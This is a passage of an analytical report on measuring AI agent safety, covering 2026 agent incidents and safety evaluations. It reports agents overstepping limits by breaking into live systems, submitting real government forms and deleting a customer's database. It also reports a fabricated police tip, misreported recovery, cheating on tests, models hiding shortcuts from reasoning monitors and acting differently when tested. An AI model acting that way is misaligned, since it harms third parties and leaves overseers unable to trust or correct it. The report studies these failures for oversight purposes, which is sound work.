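In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed milder incidents involving its Claude models. In some, the models exploited simple software flaws, got around limits on access to public data or submitted forms they should not have, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was made up.

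Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, after practice environments failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). The State Department had not processed any of the forms when someone discovered them.

Twenty unfinished forms are a nuisance rather than a serious agent failure. The false tip is more worrying because police could have acted on it. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones, which seems fair if severity means harm done. They are more informative as failures in use, because they show that nothing reliably stopped an agent in a test from acting on the real world. The trigger, a practice page failing to load, was also easy to count, but most testing teams would treat it as a maintenance problem and never report it to the people responsible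 for safety.

Anthropic already had reason to check its test environments. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it began doing after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

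So by the end of July Anthropic knew that models under test could do damage on the live internet, but 19 of the 20 visa forms came after that. The two problems differed, since the cybersecurity exercises had a connection that Anthropic did not know about, while some other tests may have used the live web on purpose. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

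### A probed website and a deleted database

Also in October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The summary of Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that involved the company Trajectory Labs and happened during a test of how well a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions. The agents impersonated Epoch AI's staff but got no private data.

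By then, anyone running such a test must have known the risk was not new, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all disclosed incidents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises in late July. AISI knew of no real harm, and it asks readers to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of its own choices in designing the test.

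These incidents all involved testing or a developer's internal work, but in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, was a software investor building an application with the agent, and he posted publicly about the episode as it unfolded. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had already complained that the agent ignored instructions and covered up faults with invented data. After the deletion, the agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

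The agent's explanation, that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without having a record of why it acted. The evidence that a barrier was missing is stronger. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of the development and live databases, which would have protected Lemkin's data however the agent behaved.

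### What the four cases have in common

| | Hugging Face | Visa forms | Epoch AI's website | Replit database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier similar events** | Forbidden internet access in May, control of a server in June | One form in May, before 19 in August | Public reports of similar events at three other organizations | Ignored instructions and invented data in the same project |
| **Barriers that failed** | Internet block, separation between agents | Practice site, and any limit on submitting real forms | Whatever should have kept the test away from other people's websites | An instruction to change nothing |
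| **Monitoring gaps** | Monitors of reasoning not running on these tests | The May form apparently led to no effective fix before August | Not in Epoch AI's summary | The customer depended on the agent's own account |
| **Time to detection** | Eight days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's alert | At most about five months for the first form | Not in Epoch AI's summary | Apparently about a day |
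| **Who discovered it** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Apparently Anthropic | Not in Epoch AI's summary | The customer |

In every case the agent could reach a live system that it had no need to change. This was a latent condition, in Reason's sense, and people could have found it beforehand by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test, or to write to the live database from the development tool. The share of such attempts that succeed measures failures found in checks, and it is fairly hard to game if someone other than the testing team chooses what to try. At OpenAI, though, a simple check would probably have found no problem, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

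In at least three cases, smaller failures of the same kind came before the main incident. For a company, these are probably the most useful warning sign, because it can use them without knowing what caused them. If an agent gets past a barrier once, other agents with the same model and the same kind of task are likely to get past it too. But early failures are easy to overlook or dismiss. One visa form in May would have looked like a curiosity, and a team that wants a clean record can classify it as a fault in the practice site.

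Blocked tasks appear in two of the cases, and in a third if the Replit agent's explanation is right. An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means has to stop or find another way, and developers have often trained it to keep going. Only the ExploitGym figures compare blocked tasks with ordinary ones, so we don't know how strongly blocked tasks would predict incidents elsewhere. Agents in ordinary offices must often encounter missing files and broken web pages, and they rarely respond with an attack.

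Time to detection gives a company a single number to reduce, but that number depends on when the clock starts, as ambulance response times did in England. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could report eight days if it counted from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, or 54 days if it counted from about May 26, when agents first reached the internet without permission. Counting from the first barrier that failed would be more useful, but companies will be tempted to use the later start because it gives a shorter time.

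Like the refinery disasters, these four cases are a selective sample. To learn how often the same signals appear without a serious failure, someone would have to count the signals across many agents.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Catalogs of incidents can't reliably supply those counts, because they depend on what people choose to publish. The Agent Incident Registry, the catalog by Kumar, HN and colleagues, holds 487 records. In 92 of them, about a fifth, the agent failed without any attacker being involved, as seems to have happened in all four cases above. Security researchers earn credit for publishing attacks, whereas a company has little to gain from publishing its own accidents, so that fraction can't be taken as the share of all agent failures that happen without an attacker.

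The number of records depends on much more than how safe agents are:

$$\text{records} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share published}$$

A catalog of incidents can gain more records per year even as agents become safer. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in a year and one in a million ends in a serious failure. People notice half of those failures and publish a fifth of the ones they notice, so the catalog gains one record. The next year, agents carry out 100 million tasks at half the failure rate, people notice 80 percent of the failures, and they publish half of those, so the catalog gains 20 records. More thorough reporting may also have raised the counts of US airline incidents.

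Nobody knows the last two terms for AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch. Legal reporting thresholds also affect what becomes public. The number of incidents people notice can change abruptly, as it did in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found a January incident only because another company's disclosure prompted it to search. Until then, its record looked better than it was, and a company that never searches can keep such a record indefinitely.

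Even when a company searches thoroughly, its incident rate depends on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found only the four incidents already known by then, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, although Claude was no safer. Most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which the model had little chance to break into anything. A company that wanted to look safe could report the lower rate without saying anything false.

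The denominator of an incident rate should include only runs in which the failure was possible. For break-ins during tests, those are the runs in which the agent could reach an outside system. The UK institute's figures come closer to this than most. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, so at most 16 percent of attempts involved one, and fewer if some involved several. But the figure comes from two exercises with safety filters off, so it isn't a suitable estimate of an office assistant's failure rate.

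Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could be one incident, or 700 if each participating agent counts. The visa forms could be 20 incidents or a single fault that occurred 20 times. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so 20 forms are much weaker evidence than 20 independent failures. The rise from one form in May to 19 in August could mean that the newer runs were more reckless, that Anthropic ran the test more often in August, or that the practice site was down for longer.

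METR partly avoids this problem by grading an incident's severity on the agent's conduct. It places each incident in one of four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. An attempt that failed by luck can therefore rank as high as one that succeeded.

The size of a test set is an activity measure, and a large number of similar cases can make the set look more complete than it is. The registry sorts failures by twelve surfaces, roughly the parts of an agent system where something can go wrong. InjecAgent, a widely used test set, has 1,054 cases, but they cover only three of those surfaces, and every case starts with an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find. A model could pass all of them and still file a visa application when a practice page doesn't load.

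Catalogs still help identify what kinds of failure exist. One record of an agent deleting a live database is enough to justify checking whether other agents could do the same. A company needs its own logs to estimate how often it happens. The Decoder reports that after the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers.

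### What an investigator needs to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, offers a method for investigating incidents involving AI agents. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

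The Hugging Face break-in had all three causes. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings. The situation included impossible tasks and a server that let agents read each other's messages. The cognitive error was the agents' false belief about the scorer. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a company that only fixed the flaws in its server would not address the training or the false belief.

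To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of information:

- activity logs, including the user's prompts and the agent's written reasoning
- documentation of the system, and access to the system itself
- details of the tools that the agent used

Public reports usually leave out most of this because it is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep and show to investigators on request. Such access mattered in METR's investigation, where investigators learned about the agents' false belief from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A list of the commands the agents ran would probably not have revealed it. In the visa case, a record of pages and clicks could show that an agent submitted a form, but not whether it mistook the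 real site for a practice one. Clearer labels on test sites might help if the agent was mistaken, but the developer has a harder problem if it knew the site was real and submitted the form anyway.

Written reasoning is the best available record of how an agent understood its situation, though a model may leave out what influenced it. A company that deletes this record after a week will often have nothing to examine by the time it discovers an incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so even a six-month retention period would have been too short.

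The framework is meant to explain individual incidents. To learn whether a warning sign predicts incidents, an investigator also needs logs from comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, including runs where an agent was given an impossible task and stopped. A company has little reason to keep such logs unless someone asks for them in advance.

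## Controlled tests of AI models: whether they predict failures and how they can be gamed

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. Controlled tests provide that count, because the tester records every run. The tester also chooses the tasks and can give two models the same work. In Hopkins's terms, the results measure failures found in checks. Developers see these results before they release a model, and they have good reason to improve them.

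### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. Its true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. If the agent fails on each task with probability $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit for $p$ is the rate at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5 percent of the time:

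$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) At this limit, an agent that passed all 3,000 tests would fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks. A company that gave it 500 tasks a year could expect a failure every two years.

Larger tests lower the limit slowly. OpenAI tested several models on about 100,000 public chat conversations, which gave it a 95 percent chance of seeing at least once any misbehavior that occurs in 3 in 100,000 replies. A tester would need 30 million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10 million, which is infeasible for agents whose tasks take minutes or hours.

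The limit is too low if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing when it repeats a task. The tester has then learned about only 30 tasks, so the agent could pass every run and still fail on nearly 10 percent of all tasks. The limit also doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

The formula also applies only to tasks like those in the test. At Texas City, technicians could have pushed the blowdown drum's float up with a rod 3,000 times without learning that it wouldn't rise in liquid.

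### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers to the same question vary, so a model that refuses at first may give dangerous instructions on the five-hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question and focus on the questions where it is highest.

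They found that the worst questions get worse in a fairly predictable way as the number of questions grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where the researchers fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest questions in the test. The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

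| How rare the question is | Chance that it produces a harmful answer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 0.01% | Test of 1,000 questions |
| **1 in 1,000** | 0.1% | Test of 1,000 questions |
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.6% | Forecast |
| **1 in 100,000** | 2% | Forecast |
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 5% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here three quarters (from −4 to −3 to −2.25). A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no harmful answers, but a million questions from users would include one with about a 5 percent chance of getting a harmful answer. Even if 100,000 people each ask a question with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets one.

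Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst-case probability in sets of up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the questions.

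The advantage was much larger when they forecast the fraction of questions that would be highly dangerous. With a test of 1,000 questions, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, while the bell-curve method's were off by a factor of about 11,000. Ordinary questions evidently contain very little information about the worst ones, which is another reason to distrust an average safety score.

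A probability of failure that rises before anything has gone wrong is close to an ideal leading indicator. It can show risk growing, whereas a pass or fail result changes only once the model fails a test. But the evidence for it comes from chat models. Jones and colleagues also used 100,000 different sets of instructions to test whether models would seek power or resist shutdown, but the models answered multiple-choice questions and took no actions.

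The method would take a lot of computation to apply to agents. In most experiments, the researchers avoided repeated sampling by reading off the probability the model assigned to one particular harmful sentence. But an agent can delete a database through many different series of commands, so a tester would probably have to run each task hundreds of times. The forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions until something works.

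### Forecasts built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem of unrealistic questions by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

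This study properly tests predictive validity because it compares a measure taken from the unreleased model's replies with the model's behavior after release. It covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last, GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though it had improved its method after the release.

Across three releases, predicted and observed rates of misbehavior had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change should also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 categories, and were no better on the average score that the team had chosen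 in advance.

The forecasts were more useful when the real rate changed substantially. They beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases with large changes, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times. The difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as often as random guessing would. A safety team that watches only its hardest cases may therefore fail to notice that ordinary behavior is getting worse.

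The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real computing environments. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

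That is a bad sign for agents, which depend on their environment far more than chatbots do. The main study also left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software and OpenAI's coding tool, where much agent work happens. The team ran a separate experiment for agents, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems, so a second model simulated the responses from the agent's tools.

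The second model simulated sessions more convincingly when it had the original code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. A model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time when the second model had these resources, compared with 11.6 percent when it did not. This shows that the simulation looked real, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

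This method, too, can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing one.

The simulation may also miss risks in long tasks because it regenerates only a single reply. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that risk can build up over many steps, or through an agent's stored memory, without any one step looking unsafe. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the chat forecasts, but chats are usually short. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company on a model it designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its existing deployment evaluations "had not captured".

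Testers can instead simulate a failure that has already happened. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what customers would see. Still, the result shows that a test based on a known incident can reveal a deterioration in time to act on it.

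### Gray Swan's ranking of agents that cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different developers' agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 tests, including one for cheating that 20 models have taken. The cheating test consists of 25 scenarios in which an agent could satisfy an automated check, or reach its goal, by improper means. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

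| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% each |
| **Google's Gemini 4 models** | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| **Four open-weight models** | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Differences between adjacent models are less certain because there are only 25 scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

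Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the score harder to game. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, perhaps including some whose models it ranks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. This arrangement is better than having developers test their own models, but Gray Swan can still lose business by publishing a bad result.

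The argument for using such a score is that small misdeeds and large ones share causes. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this claim. It is the more plausible half of Heinrich's triangle, and there is some evidence for it in AI. Faisal cites Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But that doesn't show that ranking different companies' models would predict which of them will destroy a customer's data.

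The incidents of 2026 can't settle whether the ranking predicts failures. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests that year. But those break-ins involved earlier models, at least some of them with reduced safeguards. Both companies also searched their records and published what they found, which other developers may not have done.

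User complaints are another possible source of data. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which a classifier rated 121 as severe. The site presents them as unverified reports. As with other incident catalogs, outsiders can't calculate failure rates from it because they don't know how much people use each model.

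In a convincing study, someone who doesn't know the models' test scores would count failures per task in real work. Comparing models across companies would repeat the problem that Elliott and colleagues found with injury rates, because customers may give the most trusted models the most dangerous work. It would be better for one company to randomly assign similar tasks to a model with a low cheating score and one with a high score. If one model caused one serious error per 10,000 tasks and the other caused five, the company would need roughly 30,000 tasks per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large software company could do this in a few months by studying errors that it can reverse.

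Even then, cheating would be only one indicator. On another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A company whose agents read email from strangers might care more about that result.

### Agents that behave worse in teams

Safety scores for single agents may not apply to agents that work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studies teams of cooperative agents that behaved less safely than the same model did alone, and traces much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or deflected them to others. Each agent kept to its own part of the job, so none took care of overall safety.

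The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole system. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

This suggests that a company could track how often any agent checks for danger before an irreversible step, without waiting for something to go wrong. The evidence for this measure is better than for most candidates, because the researchers compared the same model in both settings and found that less checking accounted for much of the difference in safety. But they used constructed tasks, so it remains uncertain whether teams that check less also have more accidents in real work.

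If a company only counts checks, agents can easily game the measure. An agent can write "backup verified" in its log without opening the backup, much as supervisors at Texas City initialed checks that nobody had finished. It would be better for the company to plant a problem, such as an empty backup file, and record how often an agent reports it before the team deletes the original.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor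 cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

A company that tested agents only in isolation might therefore measure a cheating rate near the lower figure and see one near the higher figure in deployment. The effect also carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, against 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A tester could account for this by showing agents a teammate's cheat in some trials and reporting the cheating rate for those trials separately.

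### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can accidentally corrupt a safety measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that a training run mistakenly exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

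A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterward. The model would have seemed much improved to anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed openly.

Rewarding a low injury rate can mislead managers in the same way. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, of which workers report 89. It then introduces a bonus for a low injury rate, and reported injuries fall by 61 percent, to about 35. If the unreported share has risen from 11 to 36 percent, the true number of injuries is about 54. The refinery has become safer, but by less than its records show, and the number of unreported injuries, which nobody can investigate, has almost doubled. Google's model may not have improved even that much, because a drop in open discussion of shortcuts doesn't show that it took fewer.

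A worker who hides an injury knows what the bonus depends on, but a model can learn to leave out its shortcuts without anyone intending it. The penalty makes the model less likely to write about a shortcut, and if the shortcut still earns a good score, the model will keep taking it. Appeals to honesty might persuade the worker, but to correct the model, the developer has to change the training.

Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. The same argument applies to any company that uses written reasoning to detect misconduct, as OpenAI does with its monitors. Google could see the distortion only because it had an independent way to count shortcuts, including those the model didn't mention.

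Instructions can also change a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more, and cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test's infrastructure.

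If a company also uses the strict instructions in its real work, the lower rate may be a genuine benefit. But a developer could add them only to its safety tests, which would cut the published score by three quarters without changing the model.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even when the developer is honest. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported that large language models often know when people are evaluating them. Williams and colleagues have since measured how much more recognizable tests are than ordinary use. Using GPT-5.2, they compared real ChatGPT conversations with simulated ones and with standard tests, in three ways:

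| | A detector identifies it as a test | The model's reasoning mentions a safety test | The model reasons about how its work is overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real conversations** | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| **Simulated conversations** | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| **Tests for covert misbehavior** | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| **Tests for cheating** | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| **SWE-Bench, a coding test** | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

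The detector in the first column was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole transcript and had to classify it. A model busy with a task might never attempt that classification. The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, but the result shows that the transcript contains information a model could use.

How much awareness distorts a score depends on how much it changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it believes someone is testing it. If it believes this in 27 percent of test runs, the test will show a rate of about 7 percent, which is a tolerable error. If it believes this in 99 percent of runs, the test will show 0.1 percent, and the safety team will think it has solved the problem. Nobody knows where current models fall between these figures, because a model can notice a test without writing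 that down. Williams and colleagues found that awareness seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in safety tests than in simulated conversations.

Rates in simulated conversations were close to those in real ones on all three measures. This is one of the best arguments for building tests from real use, though again the evidence comes mainly from chats. An agent test built this way would also need believable tools and files.

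Developers can easily make the problem worse without meaning to. If they train a model on many tasks that resemble safety tests, it may learn to behave well only on tasks of that kind. They might also be tempted to penalize reasoning that mentions a test, to lower the figures in the second column of the table. Google's accident suggests that the model would then probably mention tests less often, and the developer would lose its best evidence of whether the model recognized them.

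### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, publish a better safety score and claim progress in safety without doing any safety work. The paper calls this safetywashing.

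A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A more capable agent may be less likely to delete the wrong database because it reads the instructions correctly. But the safety score then adds little to what a buyer already knows from the capability score. It also doesn't capture dangers that grow with capability, such as an agent's skill at getting around restrictions.

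Not all the 2026 tests follow this pattern. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors. In Gray Swan's cheating test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models did best, as they would if cheating simply declined with ability. But Google's Gemini models did better than many of their rivals at resisting malicious instructions and worse at avoiding shortcuts, and a single underlying ability couldn't easily explain both results. Developers can test for safetywashing by checking whether safety scores still differ between models of about the same general capability.

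AISI points out that cheating also distorts tests of ability, because a model that finds the answers online will look more capable than it is. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises under ordinary instructions, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Overestimating a model's ability errs on the side of caution when the exercises measure how dangerous it is as a hacker. But if a company uses a similar test to decide which agents can review safety-critical code, it could end up trusting an agent that isn't competent to do so.

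### What developers choose to report

Most published safety data comes from developers, as Faisal notes, so they usually decide what outsiders see. A developer can mislead without inventing data by publishing only its best result. Suppose a model cheats in 5 percent of tasks, and the developer runs a test of 100 tasks five times, changing the wording slightly each time. The best of the five results will typically show cheating in 2 or 3 percent of tasks.

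The choice of denominator can matter even more, as it did for Anthropic's two incident rates. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts, while an earlier NIST audit had found it in 0.3 percent of logs from similar exercises. The cheated passes in Kouremetis's study were about 15 percent of all attempts. That is still about 50 times the NIST figure, probably because the models, the exercises and the thoroughness of the search also differed.

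Developers also choose which dangers to test. Like InjecAgent, the well-known test sets AgentDojo and AgentHarm leave out failures that happen without an attacker, such as the one that deleted the Replit customer's data. Kumar and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's 629 security cases are all staged attacks and that AgentHarm covers harmful requests.

Williams and colleagues show one way to limit this freedom. They publicly registered their hypotheses and forecasts before examining the outcomes for GPT-5.4. At first, their method beat the estimates from difficult prompts in 8 of 9 categories (p = .006). They then found two mistakes in their data, both of which had favored their method. One was a typing error that recorded a rate of 267.7 per 100,000 as 74. After the corrections, the method won in 6 of 9 categories (p = .047), and the team wrote that readers should no longer treat the result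 as confirmatory. The paper reports every stage of the analysis, so readers can see how much the result weakened, which they could not have seen from a single published score.

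## What monitoring of deployed agents and driverless cars shows

For a long time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action before taking it. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate could be high because the agent rarely proposed anything dangerous or because few users read the requests, and the rate alone can't show which. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 percent, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by a reviewer who reads nothing.

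Most counts an operator can collect while agents work are ambiguous in the same way. The table sorts common counts into Hopkins's three types: activity measures (A), failures found in checks (B) and failures in use (C).

| Count | Type | Why a lower number may not mean more safety | Second measure that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overdue fixes** | A | Staff close fixes they haven't finished | Retests of closed fixes |
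| **Permissions the agent doesn't need** | B | Staff have redefined what it needs | A log of the permissions it used |
| **Planted dangerous requests that reviewers approve** | B | Reviewers have learned to recognize planted requests | New kinds of planted request |
| **Blocked actions** | C | The filter misses more | Planted attacks |
| **Interruptions by users** | C, in part | Users have stopped watching | Planted mistakes |
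| **Sessions with checks switched off** | C | Users have written rules that make the checks pointless | Share of actions that no check examined |
| **Rollbacks** | C | Nobody noticed the damage | Comparison with backups |
| **Near-miss reports** | C | People have stopped reporting | The same events counted from logs |
| **Time to detection** | C | The slowest cases are still undiscovered | Planted failures with a known start |

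A rise in near-miss reports is also hard to interpret. It may mean that danger has increased or that staff have become more willing to report, as with workplace injuries.

### Planted commands

To test how carefully people review an agent's requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one of the agent's requests showed a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

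This is much better evidence than the approval rate because the researchers knew the right answer to each planted request. It also suggests that the number of requests is part of the problem. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They evidently read some of what they approve, so a company may get more scrutiny by asking for fewer and larger decisions.

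The human reviewers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. The reviewers refused 15 percent of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of those it let through. Together, they would have missed 110 commands in this study, only six fewer than the automated check alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Someone who owns a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Willison accepts that people tire of approving actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and points out that 11 percent of the commands still got past the automated check.

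A company can run the same kind of test on its own reviewers with fairly little effort, for example by planting 20 dangerous requests. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of such requests in the long run will catch 15 or more of the 20 about 99 percent of the time, while one who catches half will do so only about 2 percent of the time. The planted requests need to vary, because otherwise reviewers may learn to recognize them and approve everything else.

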